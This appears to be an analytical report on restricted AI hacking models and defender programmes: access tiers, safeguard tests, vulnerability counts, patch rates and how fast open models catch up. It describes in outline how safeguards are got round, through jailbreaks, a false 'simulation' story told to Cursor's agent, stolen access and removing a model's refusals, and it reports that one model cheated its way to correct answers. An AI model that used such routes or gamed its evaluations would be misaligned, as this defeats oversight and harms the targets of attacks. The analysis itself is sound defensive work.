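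Anthropic's product of this kind, Claude Security, scans a customer's code for flaws. For each flaw, it returns the type, the severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve the fix before anyone applies it. The customer cannot ask the scanner to write an exploit. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can run these scans with Mythos without joining the Cyber Verification Program.

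This lowers the risk but does not remove it. Anthropic intends the tool for code the customer owns, but anyone can download open-source code and claim a reason to scan it. A precise description of an unpatched flaw would save attackers the work of finding it, though they would still have to write the exploit. Attackers can also discover a flaw by studying the patch that repairs it.

Anthropic applies similar rules to companies that use its models to serve clients. In a managed service, the company's staff run the model and give the client a finished report or repaired code. Anthropic also considers applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, since this would give unvetted people access.

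### Monitoring and the records it needs

A filter that looks at one request at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Anthropic therefore monitors patterns across many requests, and by default it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days. When it introduced this rule in June, it said the data would help it detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that the company promised not to train models on the data and to delete it after 30 days.

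The rule causes problems for customers in regulated industries, some of whom cannot let a supplier keep their data. Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In November, Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe were among the companies testing it. Until it is widely available, Anthropic lets some organisations use its restricted models with no data retention. This is a significant gap, because Anthropic would have few records to examine if one of those organisations misused the model or lost control of an account.

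Companies can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, but Bedrock cannot yet support the human review of automated warnings that the Cyber Verification Program normally requires. For now, Anthropic therefore offers the programme there only to organisations exempt from data retention, which are the customers whose activity it is least able to review.

### What happened when people tested the controls

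Anthropic tested its three access tiers on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each tier's safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for Defense Access blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Those for Red Team Access blocked none, and 34 of the 50 attempts succeeded.

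The filters clearly distinguish between tiers. An ordinary user completed no attacks, and Defense Access cut the number of completed attacks from 34 to four. But someone with Defense Access, the easiest kind of approval to get, could still sometimes complete a full attack. Because the test had only ten challenges, all four successes may have come from one or two of them, so the true rate could be quite different. The benchmark was also designed to measure hacking ability, so it is a weaker test of how well the filters would resist someone who disguised their purpose.

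The most important result for judging the programme is that the Red Team safeguards did not limit an approved red team on these tasks. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 68% of attempts with those safeguards and 67.6% with none, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic still blocks some actions at this level, such as deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Otherwise, safety depends on approving the right people, protecting their accounts and noticing misuse quickly.

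Attackers can also try to jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on almost any forbidden request. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported Anthropic's claim that outsiders working for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in Fable 5 and had found none. Specialist testing organisations also found none.

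This is encouraging, but six people working full-time could put in 1,000 hours in about a month. A public model faces far more people for far longer. An attacker may also need only a narrow jailbreak that works for one kind of exploit. A disputed claim about a jailbreak led to the US directive that took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch.

A false story can get an attacker past some safeguards. In August 2026, hackers told the AI agent of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies, Mediasat reported. Cursor's agent is a different product, so the incident does not measure the safeguards on Fable or Daybreak. But the penetration tester's request raises the same problem, because an attacker can claim to have permission and the model has no good way to check. Identity checks help because they give the developer evidence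 from outside the conversation.

Approved organisations and their suppliers are another weak point. At least one report describes people gaining unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a third party. Even a carefully chosen partner adds employees, computers and contractors that an intruder could exploit. This risk is the reason for technical rules such as those on API keys, the secret codes that let programs use the model. Anyone who copies a key can also use the model, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys, even for its lowest tier.

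Finally, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the file by training another model on its answers, which developers call distillation. Anthropic considers this a threat to restricted access because the copy may have the abilities without the safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic had previously reported that the techniques now used in Fable 5.2 reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic also describes distillation as happening on an industrial scale, and the remaining 1% to 10% could still be useful to a rival.

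### What the restrictions cost honest users

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic expected its classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. It acknowledged that it had tuned them cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. The rate could be much higher than average among security programmers and virologists.

The filters have since become less intrusive. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. However, its figures count all blocks without separating out the mistaken ones.

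Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous and 900 were harmless. A 55% reduction leaves 450 blocks. If the new filters still catch all 100 dangerous requests, mistaken blocks have fallen from 900 to 350 with no loss of protection. If they catch only 50, mistaken blocks have fallen to 400, but 50 dangerous requests now get through. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how often the filters block harmless requests and how often they miss dangerous ones.

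Verified defenders can also end up with a weaker tool than they expected. Daybreak Blue users can use Astra, OpenAI's flagship, only with the same safeguards as the public, so to get fewer refusals they have to switch to a weaker model such as GPT-6 Sol. Attackers, meanwhile, may find a rival model with no such restrictions. OpenAI says it is working on extending looser safeguards for Astra to Blue users.

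According to iTnews, Fable 5 became less useful, without notifying the user, if it detected an attempt to build a competing frontier AI. Most of Fable's filters notify users when they pass a request to an older model, so users can rephrase it or apply for access. Users have neither option when a restriction is hidden, and they cannot know whether a poor answer comes from the restriction or from the model's limits. This restriction also protects Anthropic's commercial position, which makes it harder to defend as a safety measure, although a rival's model could be dangerous too.

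Anthropic aims to answer requests for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but it says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that tier while they wait, which makes the delay less disruptive for large teams. Independent penetration testers cannot apply for Red Team Access as individuals.

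### The dispute over Daybreak Blue's data

In late October 2026, OpenAI told members of its trusted-access programme that from 29 November it would train its models on their Daybreak Blue sessions. *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's email, which said this would apply "even when the 'improve the model for everyone' setting is off". The rule covered personal accounts but not business customers.

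The announcement angered researchers partly because OpenAI had required them to turn on extra account security to join, which automatically switched off training on their data. They therefore had reason to think their work would stay out of future models. Security research is also unusually sensitive. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) points out that a session may contain a client's code or an unpatched flaw in another company's product. Researchers worried about handing over discoveries they had not yet reported.

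OpenAI said the data would help it improve its safeguards against misuse. This is plausible, because examples of real defensive work could help train a filter to stop blocking such work. But OpenAI had not explained whether it would remove unpatched flaws from the data, how long it would keep the sessions or whether staff would read them. A model that memorised an unpatched flaw might reveal it to someone else, although there is no evidence that this has happened.

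An earlier dispute had made some researchers suspicious. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had uploaded drafts about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, to OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced its own proof. The company denied using their drafts for training.

After the complaints about Daybreak, OpenAI sent a second email promising a way to opt out. By the end of October it had not said how or when this would work. OpenAI was also ending individuals' API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November. They could keep using it in Codex or move to a business account, which would restore API access and exempt them from the training rule. Large customers thus had API access and the training exemption from the start, while independent researchers, who often find flaws in software they do not own or profit from, were promised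 an opt-out only after complaining.

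## What partners found and fixed

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Whether this worked depends on how many flaws the defenders found and, above all, how many they fixed.

### Who took part and what they could share

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, which used the model mainly to search their own code. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and computer hardware, industries with few members in the first group. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic offered participants usage credits, and it also ran its own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model.

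At the launch, Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry, in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*. Its partners were less free to share because they had signed confidentiality agreements, at their own request. Anthropic later revised these agreements so that partners could pass findings and advice to other companies' security teams and to the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme left most of them out, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The revision allowed partners to share but did not require them to, and a company has little reason to publicize flaws in its own products.

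### What the models found

Anthropic reported on 22 May that, after a month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity, and that together they had found more than 10,000. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

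Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older model Opus 4.6. This is one of the more useful results because it counts repairs. Mozilla ran the tests before it released version 150, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). The comparison with version 148 is rough because Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search.

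In October, Anthropic announced the largest figure: partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Its own open-source scans had found another 5,500 by October. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, more than 33,000 flaws had so far received a high or critical rating. The partner figures came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the partners that found the most were the most likely to respond.

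The CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, gained about 95,000 entries in 2026 up to mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Many of the partners' 129,000 flaws must therefore be missing from it, probably because they were in companies' internal systems or the companies fixed them without announcing it. Outsiders cannot check these flaws or find out how many the partners have fixed.

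Results from GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's restricted model of November 2026, suggest that one round of searching is not enough. Several months after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The Indian Express also reported that the model helped write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI has sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings, each with a proposed patch. These are OpenAI's own figures, but Mozilla's ratings give the Firefox result some independent support.

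### From suspected flaw to patch

Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's open-source work because the company publishes counts for each stage. The table gives those counts for the flaws Anthropic had found by 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws | Share of the previous stage | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% | The model rated them medium or low |
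| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% | They were waiting for a reviewer |
| Valid | 1,587 | 91% | They were false alarms |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 69% | They were real but less serious |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but less reliable about how serious it was. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, which meant reproducing each flaw and rating its severity again. The number of flaws fell after the model's own sorting mostly because there were too few reviewers. Nobody had yet checked 4,450 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical.

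Of the 1,752 suspected flaws that people checked, 62.4% proved real and serious. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 suspected flaws and estimated that nearly 3,900 were real and serious. This assumes that the unchecked flaws are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones, which may be optimistic if the reviewers started with the most convincing.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The 530 include 175 flaws that only Claude had rated as serious, because some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a check, so they are not all among the 1,094 in the table. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

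Comparing the 75 patches with the 23,019 suspected flaws would be misleading, because most of those flaws were less serious and maintainers had not yet heard about the great majority. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

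Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still early in the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows. It had probably missed some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. And maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but an average taken so early probably leaves out the slowest repairs.

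### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He described spending almost all his days on security reports in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a post on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. For each report, he has to verify the claim, judge how much it matters, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and write a public explanation. The reports were much better than before, which meant more work because he could not dismiss them quickly. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a break it called the "curl summer of bliss" on the same blog.

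Mythos Preview's first scan of curl, in May, produced five reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recounts that Stenberg's team judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug, which left one confirmed vulnerability. Other researchers then searched the same code, and a later version of curl fixed a record 18 catalogued flaws. AISLE, a company with its own AI tool for finding flaws, claims credit for six of them. The one confirmed vulnerability from the first scan therefore did not mean that curl was nearly free of flaws.

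In October curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and leaves their maintainers to check the findings. The first batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that the team had confirmed five, all of low severity, and had classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and following its advice would have introduced a vulnerability.

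The scanner rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, so it had not exaggerated the danger much. The disagreement was mostly about whether such small bugs count as vulnerabilities, and curl had recently become stricter about what qualifies. But the maintainers still had to read 45 long reports. Some of the proposed patches were almost right, though more often a person had to work out the fix. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

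Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Although Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, these customers fixed over 20 times as many flaws as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's reports by 22 May. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the repairs. A company can assign staff to fix its own code, while reports to open-source projects usually have to wait for a volunteer.

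Several groups are trying to speed up repairs:

- In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies to help maintainers sort and fix reports, according to the Atlantic Council.
- In August Anthropic announced $35 million in usage credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate the work. Credits pay for more use of the model, and do less for a project that lacks people to review the results.
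- A coalition called Athena pools findings, removes duplicates and builds fixes before the flaws become public. Chainguard (2026), the security company behind it, said in July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities.
- Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI before its engineers have finished testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

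Canonical's approach saves time by moving some of the risk to customers, because a hasty patch can break a working system.

### What outsiders could check

The security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed by the results of 22 May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it strange that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

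Anthropic had already explained that it keeps a flaw private for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users can update first. This is a good answer for unpatched flaws, but it doesn't settle Schneier's other claim. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6, but other people and tools later found flaws in curl that Mythos Preview had missed.

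Anthropic also publishes a ledger meant to let others check its claims later. For each flaw it plans to report, it posts a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed. A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real or important.

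The ledger was slow to become useful. According to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), by late July Anthropic had added nothing to it since May, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. Disclosure rules could not explain the delay for those findings. Anthropic updated the ledger on 26 August.

Patrick Garrity audited the new version in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities and helps customers decide which ones to fix first. VulnCheck may gain customers if people believe that AI is producing a flood of mostly unimportant findings, so its commentary deserves some caution, but its counts come from Anthropic's public data. Garrity found that only 2,736 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had reached the ledger. The ledger marked 202 as fixed, while Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard, and Garrity concluded that the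 figures did not reconcile.

The table sets out how the figures changed. "About 2,300" is the sum of the findings that the ledger listed as disclosed or fixed.

| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

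In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws to its total since September, while the ledger showed only 15 more fixes. The dashboard shows 208 new patches over the same period, so whether repairs had almost stopped depends on which count is right.

The two counts probably measure different things. In November the ledger listed 4,866 findings as disclosed and 217 as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The total of 5,083 nearly matches the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the ledger does not seem to be missing reports. More likely, it still lists about 400 patched flaws as disclosed, perhaps because Anthropic waits before revealing their details. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026)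 also compares VulnCheck's audit with the dashboard and concludes that some of the criticism is valid and some misreads Anthropic's figures. It adds that neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

Garrity's finding about severity is harder to dismiss. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Anthropic reports the most serious-looking flaws first, which partly explains Claude's high figure, but those flaws should then look serious to maintainers too. The true gap may be wider. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, so the comparison would mostly exclude flaws that maintainers dismissed.

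Garrity also questioned the share of findings that Anthropic counts as true positives, which had risen to 94.2% by November. Anthropic (2026) explains that this share covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. The 94.2% is therefore evidence that the model rarely reports a flaw that does not exist, but it does not show how often the model finds new bugs worth fixing.

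Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's questions about the November audit when the magazine published its article. It had acknowledged on 8 October that its capacity to check findings was a bottleneck, and the dashboard supports this. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest. It sent a further 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the same independent check. The delay therefore begins before a report reaches a volunteer, and Anthropic is responsible for fixing part of it.

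Waiting is risky because other people may find the same flaw. Garrity identified 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. The team behind OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, has seen several bugs found first with AI and then independently by another researcher. Hackaday reported that the team now plans more frequent releases for this reason. If researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can probably find them too.

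### Whether the public is safer

Finding and patching more flaws does not by itself make people safer. Better evidence of improved safety would be that attackers exploit fewer flaws or that users install patches sooner.

Security companies that count exploited flaws disagree about the trend. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Recorded Future counted 215, up 34% on a year earlier, according to ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026). Rapid7 (2026) counted 40 in the second quarter, down from 45 a year before. The companies use different sources and periods, and none of the three counts shows a clear fall.

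However, attackers have not kept up with the growing number of new flaws. VulnCheck found that published flaws rose by 45% while exploited flaws rose by 10%. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is about the same share as for flaws in general.

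Garrity takes this as a sign that the dangers of AI-assisted discovery have been modest so far and the claims about it overblown. But a successful programme would also lead to low exploitation. A flaw that maintainers patch before any attacker finds it looks the same in these statistics as a flaw that no attacker would have wanted. Exploitation also often comes to light months or years after publication, so the figures for 2026 will rise.

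The evidence on patching speed is mixed too. Software makers are releasing more fixes. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 by mid-November 2026, after averaging around 100 a month in 2025, and Oracle moved its main security updates from every three months to every month. But users still have to install all of them, and Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard that its count of patched flaws does not cover installation. System administrators also get less help deciding what to install first, because the US standards agency NIST, which used to analyse most catalogued flaws, now prioritises those that attackers exploit or that affect federal or critical software.

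A patch can increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security reported that Google found at least one operation in which AI turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. The time available to respond also appears to be shrinking. According to VulnCheck, the median time between publication and known exploitation, among exploited flaws, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This does not show that AI caused the change. Recorded Future (2026) found that most attackers who used AI in that period were improving familiar methods, and that few attacks were fully autonomous.

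These figures don't isolate the effect of Glasswing, because the programme has no comparison group. Anthropic chose its partners for their importance, and they tend to have larger security teams than other organisations. Other AI tools were improving at the same time, and publicity about Mythos Preview led many organisations outside the programme to search their own code. Mozilla might have found many of its 271 flaws with a different model and the same effort. Anthropic could have learned more by choosing 300 suitable organisations in June, admitting half at random and the rest a few months later, and comparing how quickly the two groups fixed serious flaws. It would have had to justify making some hospitals and power companies wait, but it had places for only about 150 new members, so many would have had to wait anyway.

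## How long the head start lasts

A developer that restricts a model cannot control when a rival makes a similar one freely available. Researchers estimate the delay by comparing open-weight models with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers.

### How far open models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, found closed models with similar success rates, and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

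AISI also ran both models on its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range.

The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it seems to have narrowed. But the closed models in these comparisons all came out before Mythos Preview. Some of the largest jumps in ability AISI has seen came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

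The research group Epoch AI measures general ability by combining many tests into one index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier closed models. It defines the gap as the time since the leading closed model was last not significantly better than that open model. The average gap was four months. This definition of catching up is generous, because an open model qualifies if it beats the older closed model in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the data. When the open model had to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

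Even six months may underestimate the head start. Edwards and Emberson point out that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Measurements specific to hacking mostly fall between these figures. Lyptus Research rated models by how long the tasks they could complete would take a human, and found that open models trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task the best models can complete has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so at any given time open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

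### GLM-5.3 and the end of the first head start

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI was already close. It had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. However, OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own servers and filtered requests, so attackers could not use it freely.

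Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that freely available models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could be due to chance.

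By this measure, the head start lasted between four and five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and it ended abruptly. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart in July, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gained full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A single release can close much of the gap, so an average lag is a poor guide to when attackers will get a particular ability.

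Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has a commercial interest in warning people about open models. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested Z.AI's models. It judged GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models, and later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview in everything:

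- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, combined several hacking tests for Epoch AI. Counting back from August, a gap of that size would put GLM-5.3 near the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.
- The security firm Hacktron asked five models to adapt a working exploit for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, to a new target. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit to work locally but not against the remote target, even after more than 20 hours.
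- Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages, but also that it had reached some correct answers by cheating, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

Hacktron tested only one task, but the task resembles what real attackers have to do, since each target needs its own version of the exploit. Closed models seem to have lost their head start in August for building some browser exploits, but they kept an advantage in longer attacks.

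That advantage may also be shrinking. In November the testing company Vals compared models on two simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with the looser safeguards of the Daybreak programme, achieved about 81% of its goals, and a DeepSeek open-weight model achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, which required going through one company's network to reach another's, GPT-6 Sol scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol. However, GPT-6 Sol is not OpenAI's best security model, so the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-6 Cyber is probably larger.

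### Reproducing Mythos Preview's discoveries

Some researchers argued from the start that cheaper models could already find the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In April 2026, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the piece of code that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, with some background about what the code did (*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and although one small model explained it fully, another labelled the code safe.

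*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that Fort told his models which code to examine and gave them hints about what to look for. Mythos Preview had to find the right code in a very large set of files. Fort acknowledges that his experiments did not test this kind of search.

The models also raised many false alarms. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one recognised every time that the flaw was fixed, and three never did. False alarms matter much more when searching a whole program than when testing one piece of code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and a model catches all 10 but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It produces 1,998 false alarms, so only about one warning in 200 is real.

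Later work answered part of the objection. AISLE's *System Over Model*, from Fort's company, describes a tool that scans whole codebases with small models. It repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw and found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), another researcher reported reproducing such discoveries with commercial models and open-source software that organises their work. The choice of model still mattered. When the security company Vidoc attempted a replication, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

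AISLE sells a system that works with many models, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Even so, the new FreeBSD bugs are good evidence that small models can help find real flaws without being told where they are. There is less evidence that small models can build working exploits. Fort's models suggested ways to attack FreeBSD, but he did not test whether any of them would work, and none was the method that Mythos Preview had used.

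Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably gave defenders a smaller head start in finding flaws than in turning them into attacks. Defenders outside Project Glasswing could also have started searching for flaws in April with the models they already had.

### How a restricted ability spreads

A restricted ability can reach other people in four main ways: another developer achieves it independently, someone publishes the weights of a similar model, a rival trains its own model on the restricted model's answers, or someone steals the restricted model.

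Restricting a model does little to slow independent progress. Developing a model takes far longer than 16 days, so OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders keep their head start if the second developer also restricts its model.

Publishing the weights ends the head start for good. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari reported that Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks. Ding and Anderson reported that CrowdStrike, a security company, found hackers had already used DeepSeek's open model against organisations in 14 countries. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents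 attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Distillation, or training on a restricted model's answers, may work less well for hacking than for other skills. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival could not easily collect the answers it would need to copy that ability. The Decoder points out that the accusation would fit Kimi K3's uneven results. The model did well on general tests but averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models.

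If this explanation is right, the filters slow down rivals as well as attackers. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking skills. It may also have had too little time for distillation from Fable to contribute much. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June before it returned on 1 July, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July.

Theft would be the hardest route to detect. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so defenders might believe they still had a head start after losing it to their most dangerous opponent. A developer can close an account if someone steals a customer's login details, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. Restricting access reduces the number of accounts a thief could use, but it also makes the model more valuable to steal.

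### What a few months are worth

A simple calculation shows why the speed of repairs matters as much as the length of the head start. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws on the day they get access, and each month they fix the same fraction of those that remain. After a head start of L months, the share they have fixed is

1 − e^(−L/τ)

where τ (tau) is the number of months they need to fix about 63% of the flaws. The table gives the share fixed for two illustrative values of τ.

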